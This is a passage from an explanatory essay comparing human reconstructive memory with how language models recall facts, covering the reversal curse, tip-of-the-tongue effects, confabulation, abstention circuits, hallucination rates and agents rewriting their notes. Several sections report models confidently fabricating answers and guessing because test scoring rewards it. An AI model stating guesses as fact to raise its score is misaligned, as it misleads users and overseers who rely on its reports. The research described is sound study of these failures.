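In multiple-choice tests, the models no longer did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only at recalling it.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They trained six open models on invented facts stated with the name before the description. The models scored below 4% when asked for the name that matched a description. When given four names to choose from, they picked the right one 65 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The options may have helped by giving the models names to start from, since a model can recall each name's description in the direction it learned and check which one matches.

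To check this, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Between 82 and 97% of the facts the models wrote began with a name, even though the question gave a description. A model can therefore succeed in multiple choice without a link from the description to the name. Its success still shows that the fact is available, because the right cue brings it back.

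When the training statements put the description first, the models did the opposite. They could supply the name from the description 85 to 94% of the time, but chose the correct name from four options only 22 to 31% of the time, which is about chance. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him. The people who could recall "black" but not recognize it failed in a similar way, but they had lost the helpful cue. The models still had the description in the question, and the listed names kept them from using it.

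Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the two-way link inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. These models were trained to fill in hidden words, so their training included predicting a name from the text after it. This raised accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45% in Gemma 3 4B and 86% in BERT. When training never hid the name, accuracy fell back to zero.

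The researchers then compared the network's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step between two vectors led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored the two directions as separate entries, though their classifier could have missed a more complex connection.

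If ordinary models also store each direction separately, a model that has learned only the link from the band to the bassist has no direct link stored from the bassist to the band. Its failure on the reverse question is then partly a failure of encoding, even though it can name the bassist when asked about the band. The result on reverse questions is therefore weaker evidence for a recall problem than the result on rare facts.

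### How thinking brings facts back

Thinking, or writing out steps before answering, can help a model recall a fact such as a bassist's name, though the reason is less obvious than it is for arithmetic. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without thinking. Thinking raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, even when it had up to 100 attempts. It did not help more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones.

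Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. Each extra token lets the network do more processing on the question, but on the first set, accuracy declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

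The content of the thinking helps too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the model's answer or the correct one, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement from thinking. The researchers compare it to how one idea activates related ideas in human memory, which is close to pattern completion.

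People trying to remember someone's name may likewise think about where they met that person. But the cues a model writes for itself can be false. Its final answer was more likely to be wrong when its thinking contained invented facts.

The ability to search memory this way seems to depend on training. When Calderon and colleagues asked Gemma 3 models to think step by step, the models produced more occasional correct answers but became less consistent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps recall, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve this.

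### Words that models recognize but cannot name

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they may know its first letter and would recognize it at once. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in language models by giving them definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. They counted a word as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts, then tested whether the model could pick it from four options, shown in four different orders.

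Six Qwen and Llama models failed to name 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese ones. Among the failures with a clear result on the recognition test, recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese. Recognized words were also the majority in both languages when the researchers extended the test to fourteen models.

A model could pass this test without knowing the word, by choosing the option that best fits the definition. Xia and colleagues therefore replaced the right answer with a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose this decoy 28 to 41% of the time. When the right answer was among the options, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the decoy. The test therefore measures more than a willingness to pick something plausible, but part of the difference may be only because the right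 word fits the definition better.

The ratios were lower on stricter tests, which used wrong options that were closer in meaning and also required the model to define the word correctly. For the four models given both tests, the ratio fell to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese.

The best evidence comes from a test in which models had to name words from their definitions, without options to choose from. Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when given the definition of "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across the six models, when given the correct first letter, they named 62% of the English words they had missed, compared with 11% when they tried again without a hint and 5% when given a wrong letter. For Chinese words, giving the first character raised the figure from 4.5% to 34%.

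A first letter also narrows the search, so a model might try words beginning with "u" until one fits. Xia and colleagues cannot rule this out. In English, the models produced the right word from its first letter more often than they produced an equally fitting decoy from the decoy's first letter, which is hard to explain by search alone. The Chinese results showed no such difference. Either way, the models must have stored the word itself, since they almost never produced made-up words when given their first letters.

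The effect may not extend to facts. When the researchers repeated the test with capital cities, chemical elements and multiplication problems, giving the models the first letter or digit recovered only 2% of the answers they had recognized but failed to produce. Some of those failures were multiplications, which a model can work out without having stored the answer. These failures are little help in studying memory, but they do show that recognition alone is weak evidence that a model has stored an answer.

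Xia and colleagues also let the models reply "TOT" to report a feeling of knowing the word without being able to retrieve it, or "DK" to report not knowing it. A person's feeling of knowing roughly predicts whether they will recognize the answer, but the models, when asked right after a failed attempt, were about as likely to reply "TOT" for words they later failed to recognize as for words they recognized. The number of "TOT" replies depended mostly on the model. Over the 1,503 English words, Gemma 3 27B replied "TOT" four times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times.

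## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

People who cannot recall a name usually realize it and can say so. Models seem worse at this, judging by the tip-of-the-tongue reports that Xia and colleagues collected. The sixth prediction is that confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy, and is least reliable for wrong answers that fit the gist.

Answering from memory involves producing a candidate answer and deciding whether it is good enough to give. Either step can fail on its own. Reconstruction explains why the candidate is often wrong in a typical way, but not why a person or a model states it as fact.

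### When people fail to check a memory

Some people with brain damage describe events that never happened and believe what they are saying. Neurologists call this *confabulation*. In 1989, the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch described a patient, H.W., who said he had been married for about four months, though he had been married for more than thirty years. H.W. also said, correctly, that he had four children. When the interviewer asked how he had managed that in four months, he answered that they were adopted.

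Many people with severe amnesia say that they don't remember, so a poor memory alone is not enough to produce such answers. In Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa's account, a cue brings up associated memories more or less automatically, and the front of the brain then checks whether they are plausible and relevant. Part of this check is a quick sense, before any deliberate reasoning, that a memory is right or wrong. H.W.'s memory supplied a wrong number, and the check failed to stop it. Other researchers put more weight on confusion about time, in which a person mistakes an old memory for a current one, so failed checking is probably only part of the explanation.

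In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose to study confabulation in people and language models with the same task, which would use misleading cues that require active checking. They think current models lack the flexible mechanisms people use to check what they recall, so they expect models to do worse when prompts are vague.

Healthy people can often tell that they know something before they retrieve it. In 1965, Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions. When they could not answer one, he asked whether they would recognize the answer if they saw it. They recognized the answer more often when they had said they would.

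However, this feeling of knowing depends partly on how familiar the question seems. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems until they remembered some of the answers. For each new problem, people had less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. When the researchers kept the numbers of a well-practised problem but changed the operation, people often chose to recall an answer they had never learned, because the familiar numbers made them feel that they knew it. If models judge their knowledge in a similar way, they should be most likely to fabricate an answer when the subject of a question is familiar but the fact is missing.

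### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some models do have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

vector ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, or *feature*, and each a is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. The vector b is the same for every input. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a sport or a country.

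The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest. They then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that responded to 95% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.9. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. In the version of Gemma with 2 billion weights, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". At least in these examples, the model classified names that resembled familiar ones as unfamiliar, whereas people accept "sleep" because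 it resembles the words on the list.

To test whether the signal affects answers, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. They used 100 questions about unknown names, some of which the chat version of the model already declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly fewer. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, the model declined far less often. Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

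The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. It reduces attention to the name in the later heads that normally extract facts about the subject. The model therefore seems to do more than suppress an answer it has already produced.

The steering was strong, about twice the length of the vectors it altered, and its effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. But the researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had no assistant training. The signal must therefore have developed during next-token prediction, and assistant training probably connected it to phrases for declining to answer.

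### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the model was continuing the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", which is reasonable because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked in a chat what sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him.

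In the chat, one group of features still promoted the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed it. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball".

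Steering supported this account in both directions. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". However, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be very strong to work. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and these examples come from that quarter.

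The model's most informative error occurred without any steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. Some of the "known name" and "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became stronger and the model eventually declined to answer.

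The signal had responded to a familiar name, not to knowledge of a particular paper, much as Reder and Ritter's participants responded to familiar numbers. The wrong answer was also typical, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in that field. The sixth prediction describes this kind of failure, but this is one example from one model. A proper test would compare models' confidence in typical and unusual wrong answers across many questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

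### Early pressure to answer and a late correction

Whether a model declines must in the end depend on its logits. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the two relevant ones just before the model produced its first token:

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

The margin is the logit of the most probable answering token minus that of the most probable abstaining token. Abstaining tokens begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens count as answering. A model tends to answer when the margin is zero or more. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining token (e^3.25 ≈ 26). Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the sign of the margin matched whether the model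 answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. It distinguished the two with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

Because logits are sums, Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into the contributions of individual attention heads and MLP layers. To find which components mattered, they gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another, then kept the components whose gates resisted the push. These were a median of 5.2% of all components.

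Components that promoted answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that promoted abstaining. The margin in favor of answering rose until about 80% of the way through the layers, whether or not the model went on to abstain. The margin then fell sharply if the model abstained, but if the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell too little to change the outcome.

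The researchers also amplified each group of components. The table shows the average error rates after moderate amplification. It also includes a d′ calculated from these averages to separate ability from preference, as in the reality-monitoring test.

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Abstaining components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% | 1.1 |
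| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% | 1.0 |

Amplification changed how often the models answered but barely changed how well they distinguished the two kinds of question. Turning up the abstaining components therefore prevents some errors but also suppresses some correct answers, much like telling a person to be more careful.

A small classifier that received the separate contributions of these components made the correct decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin, and wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. The models therefore carry information about whether a question is answerable, and some of this information is lost when the contributions are added together.

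Removing the components labelled as promoting answers made the models answer more often, which fits the account poorly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these components help distinguish the two kinds of question, and that the difference disappears without them. If so, the labels "answering" and "abstaining" simplify what the components do.

The study is also less relevant to memory than it first appears, because most of its unanswerable questions do not involve a failure of recall. In one set, nobody has a definite answer to the questions. In another, the passage in the prompt does not contain the answer, and in a third, the researchers removed a document that the model needed. Models may recognize some of these questions as unanswerable from their wording or from a mismatch with the passage. The researchers exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong title for Adam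 Kalai's dissertation.

### Does guessing pay?

A rival explanation is that models answer because developers have rewarded them for it. Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to both main stages of training.

For the first stage, they compare producing a statement with judging one. Suppose a model has to classify statements as valid or not, where half are valid statements from the training data and half are random errors. They prove that, for a model that has only learned to predict text,

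share of errors produced ≳ 2 × share of statements misclassified

The full inequality subtracts two corrections. One is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, about 1/364 for birthdays if we leave out abstentions. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training data. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones for 20% of people, it will misclassify about half of the statements about them, or 10% of all statements. It should then make errors at least about 20% of the time. Because a model that cannot check a kind of fact also cannot produce it reliably, production and checking are less separate here than in accounts of clinical confabulation.

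The second correction is that a *calibrated* model can still fabricate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right, and likewise for other probabilities. The first stage of training pushes models towards calibration. But a model that has never seen a person's birthday could give each date a probability of 1/365, which would be perfectly calibrated, and any date it named would almost certainly be wrong. To avoid the error, it has to abstain when it is this uncertain.

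Later training should teach models to do this, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from a guess with probability p of being right is

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular tests score answers only as right or wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything, though more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained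 more.

Human preferences may also encourage models to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so models learn to sound sure.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard raised the score at every error penalty they tried.

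The same experiment shows that incentives are only part of the explanation. If models guessed only because scoring rewards it, telling them the penalty for an error should have stopped them. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions made guessing worthwhile only above that level. Either the models were overconfident, or the instructions were not enough to overcome their habit of guessing.

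*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites more favourable evidence from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These questions are easier because the model only has to rate the options it is given, whereas an open question also requires it to produce the answer. Together with the four models' overconfidence, this calibration result supports the first half of the sixth prediction, that confidence carries real but imperfect information about accuracy.

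### Is fabrication unavoidable?

A system that has to rebuild facts from incomplete traces will get some of them wrong. Some theoretical work seems to support the view that fabrication is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that basic limits guarantee a certain rate of hallucination and that incentives then increase it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs.

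That proof defines a hallucination as any difference between the model's output and the true answer. By this definition, a model that replied "I don't know" to every question that has an answer would hallucinate each time, even though it fabricated nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

Current models differ enormously in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and calculates how often they give a wrong answer when they fail to give a correct one:

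rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the same version of the test, which dates from October 2026. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%.

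What a model has stored affects how often it lacks an answer, but whether it then fabricates one depends heavily on how readily it abstains. When they lacked an answer, a tiny model fabricated much less often than one of the most knowledgeable models. This is evidence against the idea that reconstruction makes fabrication unavoidable, since the models with the weakest memories should then fabricate most. The experiment by Lu and colleagues also suggests that abstention matters, since an instruction to admit ignorance nearly eliminated fabrication about invented subjects without changing what the models had learned.

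A low rate is not always good, because a model could reach 0% by declining every question. A model with a high rate can also make few errors overall. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It did not get 21% of the questions right, so its rate was about 57% (12 out of 21). A small model that got 10% of questions right and had a rate of 8% would answer about 7% of all questions wrongly. Its users would see fewer fabrications but would usually get no answer.

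A model can also have a low rate without such ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led this test in October 2026 at its high reasoning setting, and also had a rate of 4% at its medium setting. We cannot tell from these figures whether Google's models are better at detecting gaps in their knowledge or only require more evidence before they answer. To find out, we would also need to know how often they decline questions they could have answered correctly.

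### Clinical categories for a chatbot

*The Character of Confabulation*, a small 2026 study, borrows the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman's distinction between *spontaneous* confabulation, which is elaborate and confident, and *provoked* confabulation, which consists of brief wrong answers to direct questions. Kopelman made the distinction in a 1987 study of patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to alcohol. He argued that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory, since healthy people make similar errors when they recall a story after a long delay.

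The study turns these descriptions into three measurements. It treats low entropy in the choice of tokens as a sign of confidence, the amount of added detail as a sign of elaboration, and the gap between the model's stated and actual confidence as a sign of failed self-monitoring. It uses these measurements to sort answers into six categories.

The tested model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion weights, answered trivia questions with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, it declined to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but 66% of its answers were confabulations (29% of all answers were spontaneous confabulations and 37% were provoked).

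The version that reasons would rank higher on accuracy alone, with 17 correct answers per 100 questions against 3 for the other version. It would rank lower if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one. With at least 66 wrong answers, it would score −49 or less. The other version, with at most 28 wrong answers, would score −25 or more. Reasoning helped larger models recall facts they had stored, but this model had probably stored few of the answers, so it had more opportunity to invent them.

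The results come from 200 answers by one very small model, and the researchers checked their categories against only 50 answers labelled by hand. Agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low entropy is also a doubtful measure of confidence in a fact, because a model can assign high probability to the wording of a sentence even when the fact in it is a guess. The clinical terms also fit loosely, because spontaneous confabulation in patients often occurs without a question, while every answer in this study was a reply to one.

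## Which features of memory does only one side have?

The seventh prediction is that recalling something can change what is stored. Psychologists have good evidence that recall affects people's later answers, although they disagree about whether it alters the original trace. A language model's weights stay the same however often it answers a question. This is one of several basic differences between the two kinds of memory that limit how far the predictions apply to models.

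### What recall does to a human memory

Recalling something usually makes it easier to recall again. Psychologists call this the *testing effect*, and its deliberate use *retrieval practice*. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* describes an experiment in which some people studied a list of 40 words five times, while others studied it once and tried to recall it four times. The people who only studied remembered more words after five minutes, but those who practised recalling remembered more after a week. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* cites an average benefit of half a standard deviation, which would move an average student to about the 69th percentile.

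Recall may also preserve errors. Bridge and Paller, in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, had 12 people learn the positions of 180 objects on a screen. The next day, they put 120 of the objects back from memory, without correction. On the third day, they placed all 180. They were more accurate with objects they had placed the day before than with objects they had not seen that day. However, they put 69% of the objects they had placed on the second day closer to that day's position than to the original one. Bridge and Paller conclude that people store what they recall, including the mistakes.

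A shift in a person's memory of an object before the second day could also explain the 69% figure. Both placements would then show the same shift even if the first had no influence on the second. Brain recordings from the second day partly predicted how closely the two placements would match, but this is also only a correlation.

*Reconsolidation* is the stronger claim that recall makes a stored memory temporarily unstable, so that the brain has to stabilize it again and can change it in the process. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes the experiment that revived this idea in 2000. Nader and colleagues taught rats that a tone meant an electric shock. A day later, they played the tone again and injected the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The drug disrupted fear of the tone only in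 rats that had just heard it.

The evidence in people is weaker. Researchers usually have people recall something, then learn something new that might interfere with it. In a 2003 study, people practised tapping a sequence of keys and repeated it a day later, just before learning a second sequence. On the third day, their accuracy on the first sequence had fallen by about 57%. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated this experiment four times with 64 people in total and found an average fall of less than 1%. In further experiments with number and letter sequences, people who recalled the old sequence before learning the new one later remembered the old one slightly better than those who did not, though this difference could be due to chance.

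Other attempts have failed. In *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017) could not replicate a similar result for pictures in a study of 96 participants. In *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*, Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2022) cite a review of 168 human studies, none of which met all the proposed criteria for attributing an effect to reconsolidation. They also argue that the theory's conditions are too vague for any result to refute it easily.

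Recall seems to make some memories vulnerable. Heinbockel, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation*, gave some people a drug that raises arousal, timed to act just after they had recalled pictures paired with words. A day later, these people had worse memory for the pairs that had produced strong activity in the hippocampus during recall. Reconsolidation could explain this, but so could a new trace that formed during recall and competes with the original. Psychologists had the same disagreement about the broken glass in Loftus and Palmer's experiment. The seventh prediction fits both explanations, because in both, recall changes what memory contains.

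### A model that answers and stays the same

Asking GPT-4o for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation a thousand times would neither strengthen the wrong title in its weights nor make the right one easier to find. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, no attempt affected the next. But a person who first answered "3 July" would probably have been more likely to give that date again.

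The seventh prediction fails for parametric memory because answering a question does not in itself change a model's weights. An earlier answer can influence a later one only while it is in the context window, unless developers choose to train the model on saved conversations, including its own mistakes.

Fixed weights also don't fade. People's errors change in the days after they hear a DRM list, but a model's answers come from the same weights a year after its release as on the first day. To test the second prediction, that errors become more typical as the trace weakens, researchers therefore have to compare facts that the model learned well with facts that it learned poorly, rather than retest the same fact after a delay. The two sets of facts may differ in other ways too.

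### Notes that an agent rewrites

The seventh prediction is more plausible for *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Many agents keep notes, which the software later puts back into the context window. To save space, the agent condenses old notes and combines them with new information. If an agent overwrites a note after using it, recall can alter the stored record even though the weights stay fixed.

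*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent designed to work this way. After each answer, it reorganizes the notes it used, based on feedback about the answer. But recall can be reconstructive without changing the record. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026) describes an agent that follows links between stored notes and gathers evidence step by step. For example, it finds that a friend's video game tournament was in July, then searches for what someone else did that month. It assembles the answer in a temporary workspace and leaves the stored notes unchanged.

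Rewriting notes can considerably change their content. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined notes that models wrote about long conversations. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to start a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends and family. The note said that she was building the academy with their support. Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting and counted errors about when something happened and about whether it was planned, uncertain or real.

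| Model that wrote the notes | Timing errors at first | Timing errors by round 4 | Certainty errors at first | Certainty errors by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These figures resemble the results of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of retellings, in which cautious wording disappeared within a few steps. But Liu and Zhao warn that the notes and settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not have caused the whole increase.

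*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents' notes remained useful. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without notes. It then wrote lessons based on the correct solutions to those same puzzles and updated the lessons after each solution. After repeated updates, its accuracy on the puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. Lucky first attempts are unlikely to explain the fall, because accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once.

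In a larger test, the researchers restricted what the agent could do when it updated its notes.

| How the agent kept its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, and could see the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but could not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, and could not see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records without condensing them | 76.6% |

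Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but hiding the old notes helped almost as much as forbidding edits. When the agent could only add notes, hiding the old ones raised accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that mistakes in old notes also spread to new ones. The agents often merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, so they kept something like a gist but lost the details that made it useful.

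Notes can still help before they deteriorate. When Zhang and colleagues let four newer models manage their own notes, all four improved at first and later declined. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without notes, peaked at 58% with them, then fell to 48%. In *MIRROR*, Hsing (2025) reports that a system that rewrites a summary of the conversation at every turn had a success rate of 84%, compared with 69% for ordinary models. The task was to remember something important about a user, such as a trauma involving avalanches, while the conversation moved on to other topics. A summary that keeps only the most important facts suits this task well, and the conversations may have been too short for errors to build up.

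These results support a weaker version of the seventh prediction, that rewriting a record can distort it. They do not show that recall causes the distortion, because most of these agents rewrote their notes when new information arrived, not when they answered a question. To test recall itself, researchers could ask an agent about half of its notes, let it update all of them, and compare the errors in the two halves.

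Agents can also have a safeguard that people lack. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends regularly checking an agent's notes against a log of the original events, which the agent has no ability to edit. Neisser had no such log in his own memory to check his recollection of the baseball game that December afternoon.

### Text that models repeat exactly

Reconstructive theories mainly explain what people do after they have lost the exact details, but language models can reproduce some long texts word for word. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The model could produce nearly the whole Harry Potter book from only the opening of the first chapter. But even the largest models they tested had not memorized most books.

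Storage capacity helps explain why models memorize so selectively. Also in 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on random strings of bits. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. If the estimate holds for larger models, one with 70 billion weights can store about 252 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion tokens of training text, that is less than a fiftieth of a bit per token, far too little to keep most of the text. But a single novel contains perhaps half a million bits of information, about two millionths of the model's capacity, so the model can keep almost any particular text.

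An exact copy does not always show that a model has stored the text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages from the training data of the Pythia models. They counted a passage as memorized if a model that received its first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. They divided these passages into three categories:

- *Recitation* covers passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and religious texts.
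- *Reconstruction* covers passages with a simple repeating or counting pattern, which a model could complete without having seen them.
- *Recollection* covers everything else, including passages that appeared only a few times.

Most memorized passages were recitations, but the share of recollections rose from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. This increase suggests that large models can memorize text they have rarely seen, much as a person can remember a single event.

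Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these categories match differences inside the models. For each 64-token passage, they recorded how much attention every token gave to the tokens before it, and trained image-recognition networks to identify the passage's category from these patterns. The networks scored about 53 on the hardest of four categories (the original three plus passages that were not memorized), where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Recollections were especially hard to distinguish from the other categories.

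A simpler scheme worked better. A memorized passage counts as a *guess* if the model could predict at least about half of the continuation from the opening, and as *recall* otherwise. The score for the hardest category rose to 84. Dentan and colleagues conclude that many supposedly memorized passages are guesses, and that models may not really memorize text from only a few exposures. The new categories have a built-in advantage, though, because many predictable passages are repetitive, and repetition leaves visible diagonal lines in the attention patterns. The study also left out the MLP layers, which may hold much of what a model has stored.

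Guessed passages are reconstructions that happen to be right, and even true recall may involve some reconstruction. Dentan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which certain words in the opening of a passage triggered information about important later words, and the model filled in the rest from its general knowledge of language. If models recite this way, they can produce an exact copy from an incomplete memory trace.

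Exact recitation can fit reconstructive theory if it comes from a very reliable trace, as when people learn prayers and songs by heart. But the theory is then useful only if we can predict which traces are reliable, and for models the best predictor is how often the text appears in the training data. Exact memory can also cause errors that the second prediction doesn't cover, as with the altered riddles.

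### Facts without episodes

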